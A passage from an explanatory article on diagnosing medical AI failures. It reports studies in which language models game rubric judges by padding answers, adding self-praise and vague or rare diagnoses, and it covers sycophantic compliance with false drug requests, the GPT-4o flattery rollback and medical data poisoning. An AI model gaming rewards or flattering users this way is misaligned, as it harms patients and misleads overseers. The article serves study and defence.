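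The scores can come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They can come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Or they can come from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question, which another language model, the judge, checks one by one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

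$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric for this question has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs urgent care | 3 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 1 | No | Yes |
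| Mentions light clothing | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 3/7 = 43% | 4/7 = 57% |

The long answer gets the higher reward even though it omits the most important advice, so training pushes the model towards similar answers.

Here the clinical goal is good advice, the training target is the rubric score, and the recorded label is the judge's verdict. A recording error occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric, and a target gap exists when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

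### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. An independent panel of three leading models from different companies scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from the judge.

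With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members judged the credit undeserved. That share rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training. It rose similarly when the team used models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

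The team also tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score held up through the end of training, and the share of undeserved new credit stayed between 15% and 21%.

Label noise in an ordinary dataset stays the same while a model trains on it. When a judge marks the model's own answers, however, the model can learn to write more of the kind that the judge gets wrong. Auditing the judge on the untrained model's answers may therefore underestimate how often the judge will be wrong later in training.

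The judge gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. It credited answers that met only some parts of a criterion, credited points that the answer never stated, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

With the rubric as the declared target, this reward hacking is a data-quality failure, and the repair is a better judge.

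### Rubrics that reward worse answers

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric is at fault. In the run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

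Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalised faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be false, padded or irrelevant. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the model with different rubrics.

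*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that did change the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. A judge that had not scored the training answers then graded the model's HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage criteria were specific to each question and much like the training rubrics. For appropriateness, the judge used criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria were never used in training.

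Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward, which revealed the incentive before any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rephrasing changed it. Any developer could run this test on a new rubric with few resources.

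They then retrained the model with one change at a time:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Triple weight for critical criteria, with other weights adjusted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
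| Same criteria, with one overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also state what would make an answer fail | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights made little difference, but changing how the criteria were combined did. In the fever example, if urgent care and the other warning signs form one group with a weight of 4, the long answer gets 3/7 instead of 4/7. Adding the missing advice would then raise its reward by 57 percentage points instead of 43.

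The paper therefore attributes the loss more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. The sum does harm, but the best alternative recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. That alternative still adds the groups' scores together, so it still rewards padding, and the model trained on it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Part of the loss may also come from saying more, because the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of what the question-specific criteria required.

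Ryu, Kim and colleagues (*Eat Your Precision*, 2026) give further evidence that adding criteria to the sum isn't enough. With the standard reward, their model's coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct, which they call precision, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 3.1% of the time. Adding two criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, raised that to just 4.3%.

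What worked was a reward that combined coverage $C$ and precision $P$ as

$$F = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

which is low if either of them is low. By this measure the standard training had achieved nothing, since the average was 26.3% before it and 26.4% after. When the team trained a model on $F$ itself, the judge preferred its answers 68.0% of the time, and coverage was still 32.5%. The judge's instructions stressed accuracy and brevity, which this reward pays for directly, but the result was better still, at 84.8%, with another set of instructions.

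Training data could also have caused the fall in appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of this, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers published with the same rubric collection. Each answer was the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model. This suggests that the reward caused the fall, although the comparison is imperfect because supervised fine-tuning shows a model complete answers, while rubric training gives it only scores. The result also suggests that using a rubric to choose among a few answers is much safer than optimising against it for hundreds of steps.

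### Exploits in known places

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of the judge's quirks the model will learn to exploit, or when. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced quirks by training Qwen3-4B on the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a given irrelevant feature. Because they kept the two parts separate, they could date the start of the exploitation to the point where the bonus had made the total diverge from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

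The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. After training on HealthBench questions, the results were:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Specific words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

In this setting, the model never learned to exploit a fourth bonus, which rewarded a particular format. It learned to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain that feature. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, which may explain why the model took so long to exploit it. The self-praise exploit also did the most damage, so a developer who stopped monitoring after 200 steps would have missed it.

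The team also built a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools that reads the training log. It is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but no independent score. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, and searches for the step where the shortcut becomes established. On the three HealthBench runs, the best version came within seven steps of the reference date. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed all three. Every run in this test contained one planted exploit, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could distinguish several exploits at once.

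Unplanned exploits also appeared in a study of diagnosis. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used 959 pathology cases to train a model to list possible diagnoses, request tests and then settle on an answer. A second model checked whether the list contained the true diagnosis. Models learned to add rare diseases to the list for every case because doing so was rewarded in a few unusual cases. Some of these diagnoses were impossible for a patient of that sex. Models also gave vague diagnoses that the checker accepted as a match for many diseases. "Malignant tumour", for instance, would fit many pathology cases.

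Hua and colleagues penalized two ways of exploiting the reward, giving vague diagnoses and listing many diseases. To catch vague diagnoses, the checker compares each one with the similar diseases listed in the original case report, which are known to be wrong. A diagnosis that also matches most of those is too vague. The main reward is also higher when the right diagnosis is near the top of a short list. With an all-or-nothing reward, the lists averaged 9.56 diseases instead of 7.39, and the final diagnosis was right in 31.4% of cases instead of 38.2%.

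### Plotting the scores

In the rubric studies, exploitation has a recognisable signature, which is that the training score keeps rising while an independent judgement levels off or falls. Developers can look for it as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several hundred questions and save the untrained model's answers to them.
2. Save a copy of the model every 25 to 50 training steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, so the early copies matter.
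3. Have each copy answer the questions, and score the answers with the training judge and rubric.
4. Have a stronger judge score the same answers with the same rubric.
5. Have judges without the rubric compare each answer with the untrained model's, without knowing which is which.
6. Plot the three results against the training step, and read answers from before and after any point where they separate.

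The questions have to be new to the model. If the model trained on them, its training score could rise because it had memorised good answers, and this would look like exploitation on the plot.

| Training judge | Stronger judge, same rubric | Judges without the rubric | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Prefer the trained model | No sign of exploitation |
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Any result | The training judge |
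| Rises | Rises | Prefer the untrained model | The rubric, or how its criteria combine |
| Levels off | Levels off | No further change | Training has stopped working |

The test is only as good as the independent judge, which should come from a different model family than the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured a smaller loss of appropriateness when it used a judge from the same family. A different judge isn't enough, though, if it applies the same sort of criteria. The rise in coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 came from an independent judge's scores, and by that measure alone training had succeeded.

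The judge should also agree with clinicians. On HealthBench's test of this agreement, the judge in that study scored 0.62 against physicians' labels, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it scored only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with medical experts only slightly better than the weak training judge did, at 80.5 compared with 76.3 out of 100. The models that wrote the answers in that comparison hadn't trained against the weak judge, so its weaknesses may have mattered less there.

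Even good judges can disagree. In blind comparisons of medical answers, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided and another in 94%. On science questions, the same two judges preferred it in 1% and 90%, respectively, so it is worth using several judges and having clinicians read a sample. If developers use the independent score to choose between training runs, they are optimising it too, so they should keep another measure that they don't use for that choice.

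Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. At each checkpoint, they have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the same answers would be without it. When training works, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks because the model increasingly answers as if it had seen the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked, while the training score kept rising. However, this method can't detect a bad rubric. In the run with the stronger judge, the difference kept shrinking even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

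All of this evidence comes from research models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly from benchmark questions where other models marked the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. None of the studies measured harm to patients. Commercial developers may already have dealt with part of the problem, since recent HealthBench evaluations of leading models penalise long answers. A hospital that buys a finished model can't make the plot itself because it doesn't have the earlier copies or the training scores. It can ask the supplier for them, and its own clinicians can compare each new version with the last without knowing which is which.

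### The same wrong answer from bad text

A model can also give dangerous advice because its training text contained dangerous advice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the text in a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks commonly used to test medical models.

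This is a data-quality failure, since removing the false text would remove the harm. The plot of scores might not show it, because the false claim is in the model before the first reward and could stay unchanged throughout training.

To separate the two causes, a developer can put the same questions to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. If that copy already makes the false claim, the problem probably lies in the training text or the fine-tuning examples. If the claim appears later and becomes more common as the training score rises, the reward is the likelier cause. Both causes can be present, since a judge model that has learned the same misinformation may reward answers that repeat it. An independent check therefore needs a source outside the models. Alber's team caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing models' statements with a database of established medical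 relationships.

### Agreeing with false requests

Some wrong answers are harder to attribute to either poor data or a misspecified objective. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five leading language models to write misleading advice about drugs. In a typical request, they told the model that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. Some of the models complied every time.

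Missing knowledge doesn't explain this, because the models could match the brand names to the generic ones. They also refused far more often when the prompt said they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. Chen's team attributes this to training that puts helpfulness ahead of logical consistency. Training on a reward could plausibly produce this, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model judges favoured sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user.

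But Chen's team didn't vary the reward. Fine-tuning the models on examples of illogical requests improved their behaviour, though it would probably also have worked if the original training data contained too few refusals of such requests. The reward is the more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A better test would give the same requests to copies of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning, which outside researchers usually can't get for commercial models.

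A case at OpenAI gives more direct evidence about rewards. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no independent score to compare with the others.

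OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. Ratings, like clicks on a social media feed, record what pleased someone at the time. A patient who is told she can stop taking her tablets may well press thumbs-up, and her rating won't change if she falls ill a month later.

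## Combining the checks into a diagnosis and choosing the remedy

No single check described so far can identify every fault. No amount of extra data will correct a systematic error in the labels or a wrong target, for example. But two faults that look alike in one check usually look different in another, so an auditor can separate them by making several changes and comparing the results.

| Change | If the data are at fault | If the target is at fault | What can mimic these results |
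|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | The harm shrinks, provided that the hospital had too few patients | The harm stays | Systematic label error also stays, so it looks like a wrong target |
| Labels corrected to match the declared target | The harm shrinks | The harm stays, or grows if two errors had cancelled out | Reviewers who label the goal instead of the target make a target gap look like label error |
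| A different target on the same data | Much the same patients lose out | The model finds more of the patients who need care | If staff recorded the old label badly and the new one well, the model improves although the old target was sound |
| Stronger optimisation | The score on recorded labels rises, but the score on audited labels doesn't | Both scores rise, but the measure of the goal doesn't | Test cases that the model saw in training |
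| A comparison group without the model | Scores that staff can't see predict the target badly there too | Those scores predict the target well, but patients do no better where staff use the model | Staff who ignore the scores, or who change how they treat the comparison group |

Stronger optimisation here means training for longer, using a more flexible model or, for a language model, taking more optimisation steps to increase the reward, as in the diverging-score test.

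If a hospital doubles its training records and the model still misses the same patients, the target may be wrong, or the labels may omit much of those patients' illness. If the model identifies them after it is retrained on labels that reviewers have corrected, the labels were the cause. If it still misses them but a model trained on a different target identifies them, the original target is more likely the cause.

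### Which tests to run first

Cheap tests should come first, unless their results depend on a more expensive one. For most models, that gives this order:

1. Write down the target, the goal and the decision. This takes an afternoon and rules out a dispute that is only about words.
2. Compare predictions with recorded labels in each patient group, and tabulate missing inputs. This needs only existing records and rules out a poor fit.
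3. Retrain the model on another target, as in the experiment on healthcare costs. This takes a few days of computing. If the new model selects very different patients, faults that both models share can't explain the difference.
4. Review a sample of charts. At 15 minutes each, 400 charts take 100 hours of clinicians' time. The review rules out recording errors larger than its margin of error.
5. Measure the goal in the same patients. This may require new medical tests and the patients' consent, but it is the only direct way to measure the target gap.
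6. Withhold the model from some wards. This takes months and shows whether using the model changes outcomes or the data.

The auditor can stop checking once no remaining result would change the remedy. But if a model is already in use and may be hurting people, it makes sense to set up the comparison wards at the start, because their results take the longest to arrive.

Learning curves take little work, but they need audited labels, so they should come after the chart review. Collecting thousands of new records should also wait, because it can be the most expensive step and doesn't correct a wrong target.

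### An invented audit

A hospital uses a model to decide whom to invite for a heart ultrasound, with the goal of finding people with heart failure before they need emergency care. The declared target is whether a doctor diagnoses heart failure by the end of the year, and the recorded label is the diagnosis code. The hospital invites anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more.

Some doctors suspect that the model misses older women. The auditor finds 10,000 women over 70 with similar records, for whom the model predicts a risk of 6%. At the end of the year, 6% of them have the code. Clinicians read the notes of 400 of these women, chosen at random, and find that doctors diagnosed heart failure in 28 (7%). All 400 come in for an ultrasound, and cardiologists find heart failure in 56 (14%), including the 28 already diagnosed.

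The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ patients is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The chart review found the diagnosis in 7% of 400 patients. The 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the review is compatible with a true diagnosis rate between 4.5% and 9.5%.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 6 − 6 | 0 points | 0.5 |
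| Recording | 6 − 7 | −1 point | 2.5 |
| Target gap | 7 − 14 | −7 points | 2.5 |

The auditor can't tell the recording gap from zero, but can be confident there is a target gap. Perfect data would raise the prediction to about 7%, or 9.5% at the upper end of the margin, but the hospital still wouldn't invite these women. The harm would remain, so the objective is misspecified.

Reducing the margin of error on the 7% to one percentage point would require reviewing about 2,500 charts. The hospital has no reason to review that many, because the women would not be invited at any diagnosis rate within the present margin.

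Several other findings would reverse the verdict or weaken it:

- If the reviewers had found diagnoses in 13% of the notes, the recording gap would be 7 points and the target gap only 1. Correct codes would get the women invited, so this would be a data-quality failure.
- If the developers had declared heart failure itself as the target, the whole 8-point shortfall would be recording error.
- If the hospital invited everyone with a predicted risk of 6.5% or more, correct codes would probably be enough. The auditor couldn't be sure without more charts, because the margin extends below 6.5%.
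- If the ultrasound wrongly suggested heart failure in 7.5% of healthy women, it would find 14% when the true rate was 7%, and the target gap would vanish. A second cardiologist should read the scans without seeing the first one's conclusions, and should check them against the women's symptoms.
- If only 200 women had come for the scan and 28 of them had heart failure, the rate among those scanned would still be 14%. But the rate among all 400 could be as low as 7%, since women who felt ill may have been more likely to come.

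### Matching the remedy to the cause

The same figures show what each remedy would do for these women:

| Remedy | New prediction | Does the hospital invite them? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ten times as many records | 6% | No |
| Add patients from hospitals where doctors miss as many cases | 6% | No |
| Correct the diagnosis codes | 7% | No |
| Rename the target "heart failure" but keep the codes as labels | 6% | No |
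| Train on ultrasound results from a representative sample | 14% | Yes |
| Adjust the codes for the cases that doctors miss | 14%, if the adjustment is right | Yes |

Relabelling and wider sampling do not close the gap between the target and the intended outcome. Renaming the target does not help either, because the model still learns from records that omit half of the cases.

The hospital could also lower its threshold to 6% and invite these women without retraining the model. It would then also invite every group whose risk really is 6%, and might not have enough scanners.

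Training on ultrasound results is the most direct repair, but 56 cases are too few to train a model with hundreds of features. They are enough to estimate how many cases the codes miss. Suppose 24 of the 56 women with heart failure, or 43%, have the code. If the code is never false, dividing 6% by 0.43 to correct for the missed cases gives 14%. The same division would overstate the risk for women with obvious symptoms, whose heart failure doctors rarely miss.

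The adjustment can also go out of date once the hospital acts on it. The women it invites have a scan, so nearly all their cases are diagnosed, while doctors still miss cases among everyone else. The error rate in the codes then depends on whether the model led the hospital to invite a woman.

### Correcting for treatment and label error together

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, propose a method for this situation. Let $t$ be the care a patient receives, with 1 for a programme and 0 for no programme. Let $q_t(x)$ be the true risk under that care for patients with features $x$, and $p_t(x)$ the rate at which the proxy would be positive. If $\alpha_t$ is the proxy's false positive rate and $\beta_t$ is the share of true cases it misses, then

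$$p_t(x) = (1-\beta_t)\,q_t(x) + \alpha_t\,\big(1-q_t(x)\big)$$

and solving for the true risk gives

$$q_t(x) = \frac{p_t(x)-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}$$

The rates have to be separate for each kind of care. Guerdan and colleagues showed why by reanalysing data from the audit of the care-management algorithm, in which cost stood in for medical need:

| Patients | False positive rate of cost | Share of true cases that cost misses |
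|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 38% |
| Not in the programme | 37% | 39% |
| In the programme | 64% | 13% |

The likely reason is that people in the programme get closer supervision, which raises their costs even when their needs are the same. Suppose 40% of them truly have high needs. The cost label would then be positive for 73% of them. Correcting that figure with the rates for everyone gives an impossible estimate of 145% with high needs, while using the rates for people in the programme gives the correct 40%.

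The method builds the correction into training. A program normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty $\ell(f, y)$ for predicting $f$ when the label is $y$. For a positive label, Guerdan and colleagues replace that penalty with

$$\tilde{\ell}(f,1) = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,\ell(f,1) - \beta_t\,\ell(f,0)}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}$$

and they use a matching formula for negative labels. Averaged over the labelling errors, the new penalty equals the one the model would have incurred on the true outcomes.

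They also weight each patient by $P(T=t)/P(T=t \mid x)$, the share of all patients who got the same care divided by the share among similar patients. If half of all patients joined a programme but only 10% of those similar to a given member did, that member counts five times. This weighting makes the programme's members resemble the whole population.

The method assumes that error rates depend only on the care a patient receives, not on the patient's other features. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this assumption can be unreasonable, including in the cost example. The method also assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of care and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each kind of care.

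Someone also has to supply the error rates or enough outside knowledge to estimate them. The paper calls such knowledge an anchor, and any two of three anchors are enough. The first two are groups of patients who certainly don't have the disease, among whom the rate of positive labels is $\alpha_t$, and patients who certainly do, among whom the rate of negative labels is $\beta_t$. The third is the true average rate, such as the 14% from the ultrasound scans.

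The team compared the method with simpler ones in a simulation where the true outcomes were known. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions of patients' outcomes without treatment, at different error rates in untreated patients' labels.

| Model | 0% false positives, 40% of cases missed | 10% and 30% | 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment and label error | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
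| Has true labels but ignores treatment | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Allows for treatment but ignores label error | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 |
| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| Corrects for both, with known error rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Has the true untreated outcomes | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 |

The correction does well in every column when the error rates are known. When they are estimated, it greatly improves on a model that ignores label error in the first column but does worse than that model in the other two. In the last column, the two kinds of label error are equally common, so there is little to correct at a cutoff of 50%. The second row shows that buying better labels may not be enough, because even perfect labels left the model far behind when it mixed treated and untreated patients.

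The team also used data on 12,994 people from Oregon, where the state had offered public health insurance by lottery. They flipped some of the chronic illness labels themselves, so they knew the true error rates. The method worked well with the average rate and the no-risk anchor, but poorly whenever it assumed that some people were certain to fall ill. The highest estimated risk in the data was only about 85%, so even with perfect labels, that assumption would produce an estimate that 15% of cases were missed. A hospital can't discover such a mistake from the proxy alone, so it needs clinicians to judge whether each anchor is believable.

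### Treating the true outcome as unknown

A second approach treats the true outcome as an unknown in the model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applies it to diabetes, which doctors diagnose less reliably in people without health insurance. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it with data. This model is hierarchical because one layer links patients' features to the disease and another links the disease to the diagnosis.

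Each person has an unseen severity $u$, which depends on features such as age and weight. The person has diabetes if $u \ge 0$, and has a diagnosis only if

$$u \ge t_{\text{insurance}} + e$$

where $t_{\text{insurance}}$ is a threshold that is higher for people without insurance, and $e$ is a small positive amount that varies from person to person, for instance because some people dislike going to the doctor.

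Diagnoses alone can't determine the thresholds. If 10% of a group have a diagnosis, perhaps 10% have diabetes and doctors found them all, or perhaps 14% have it and doctors found 71% of them. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore took the thresholds from published research, which estimated that 16% of insured Americans with diabetes had no diagnosis, compared with 29% of the uninsured. If 14% of each group had diabetes, about 12% of the insured and 10% of the uninsured would have a diagnosis, so an ordinary model would predict a lower risk for the uninsured.

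They tested the approach on a national survey that had both measured blood sugar and asked about diagnoses. The ordinary models underestimated risk, especially for the uninsured, while the Bayesian model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on true disease status. Overall accuracy improved only slightly, from 85.8% to 86.2%. The published thresholds also came from the same country and nearly the same years as the survey, and few hospitals will have outside information that fits their patients so well.

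The approach depends on the right structure and good priors. The diabetes model assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis, although its designers explain how to relax this assumption. In a simulation of crime and arrests, a wrong assumption about how neighbourhood relates to crime brought back the systematic errors that the method had removed.

When the priors are weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying the uncertain values to see how much the predictions change. Suppose the codes in the heart-failure audit capture between 35% and 55% of true cases. A recorded rate of 6% then implies a true rate between 11% and 17%. The hospital should invite the women whether the true rate is 11% or 17%, so it doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the codes might capture 65% of cases, the true rate could be 9%, and the hospital would need more scans to decide.

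Correcting for a group's missing diagnoses also poses a legal difficulty. It means using group membership in the prediction, which can conflict with rules against treating people differently because of, say, their race. Mikhaeil and colleagues don't try to resolve this.

### Watson for Oncology

Both methods assume that someone can specify the true outcome. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, is harder to diagnose because its makers and critics gave different accounts of what it was supposed to learn.

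Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York worked with IBM's engineers to train the company's Watson cancer-treatment program. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented in June and July 2017. The slides attributed many of the program's mistakes to its training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had set the recommendations using hypothetical cases they had written themselves. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about these numbers.

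The hypothetical patients suggest a data-quality failure. But *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an earlier STAT investigation republished by *Scientific American*, suggests a misspecified objective. According to the article, the program was trained to learn which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not whether patients lived or died. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience, the next best thing to randomised trials.

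The separating question gives different answers for different complaints. Suppose the declared target was the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists would recommend:

| Complaint | With perfect data on that target | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One or two doctors spoke for the whole hospital | It would disappear | Data |
| The hypothetical patients were few and perhaps unlike real ones | It would disappear | Data |
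| The advice departed from national guidelines | It would remain wherever the hospital's specialists depart from them | Objective, in those cases |
| The advice didn't suit patients in other countries | It would mostly remain | Objective |

If the declared target was instead the best treatment for each patient, the doctors' preferences were imperfect labels for that target, and every row is a data problem.

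In the most alarming example in the slides, the program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. The hospital's specialists as a group are very unlikely to have preferred this treatment, so better training cases would probably have prevented the recommendation. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient received it. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents.

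The hospital also defended the hypothetical cases. It said that the team first used historical patients, in 2014, but that IBM found hypothetical ones more suitable because standards of care change quickly and old records don't reflect the newest treatments. The hypothetical cases also let the doctors include a wider range of treatments than their own patients had received. This argument is reasonable, because replacing the hypothetical patients with real ones could have made the sample more representative while teaching the program outdated treatments.

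IBM told STAT that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the past year, with national guidelines for several cancers. It told *Fortune* (Morris, 2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (Healthcare Innovation, August 2018) carried a reply by John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, who complained that some media reports, chiefly a *Wall Street Journal* article, distorted the facts.

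The evaluations couldn't show whether the program's data or its target was at fault. Most measured how often the program agreed with local oncologists, which ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Low agreement in Denmark might mean that the doctors who trained the program weren't typical of their hospital, that their hospital differed from Danish ones, or that the Danish doctors were wrong. A better test would have asked other specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering to choose treatments for real patients without seeing the program's advice. If they disagreed with the program, its data were at fault. If they agreed with it, but patients elsewhere did worse on those treatments than on local ones, its target was at fault.

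Norden's slides proposed two repairs, one for each failure. IBM could add more cases that reflected the hospital's practice, with a statistician setting the minimum number, or it could start from standard treatment guidelines and adapt them to each location. STAT couldn't establish whether IBM had adopted either proposal, though the releases IBM described seem closer to the second.

In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classifier put the case (*Incident 225*) under "lack of capability or robustness". Either a data-quality failure or a misspecified objective would fit that category, so the entry doesn't help a hospital choose between fixing the data and changing the objective.

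### What rules and checklists ask about

Adebamowo and colleagues argue that a developer can satisfy much of the existing oversight without defending the choice of target. The frameworks they discuss include US and European privacy law, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI-enabled software, the US government's AI risk framework, and reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI. They consider all of these useful, but argue that risk frameworks require documentation and monitoring while leaving targets and labels largely outside the formal audit, and that medical-device guidance can control changes to a product without requiring anyone to examine what its categories mean. They worry that people will take completed paperwork as proof that the data represent what they should. This is a broad judgement in an opinion article, which doesn't compare the frameworks clause by clause.

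Some voluntary checklists include questions about the target. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) drew partly on PROBAST, an established tool for appraising prediction studies, to write the 11 questions in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*. The table compares their checklist with METRIC, the framework for data quality, and with the ten prompts that Adebamowo's team wrote for journal editors and review committees.

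| Tool | Questions about the data | Questions about the target |
|---|---|---|
| METRIC | Fifteen dimensions of data quality | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Do the training patients resemble those the model will serve? Did everyone's inputs and outcomes get the same measurement? Are inputs missing more often in one group? | Is the target an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs? |
| Adebamowo and colleagues | How did the labels arise, and could a negative one mean that nobody tested the patient? Can a reviewer reconstruct where the data came from? | Does the proxy track the goal in every population? Could it reflect access, cost, referral or workflow instead? |

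Wang and colleagues applied their checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They found every model's target potentially concerning because readmission, like cost, measures how much care people use rather than how much they need. None of the validation studies they found had compared the models' performance between Black and White patients or between richer and poorer ones, so they could not estimate the size of the risk.

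Hospitals that buy a model need to ask the supplier similar questions. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* suggests that hospitals first ask which specific outcome they want to improve and whether they already measure it. A hospital that can't answer can't check the model's target. The article also suggests asking whether the product has worked for similar patients in a similar setting, which is mainly a question about data.

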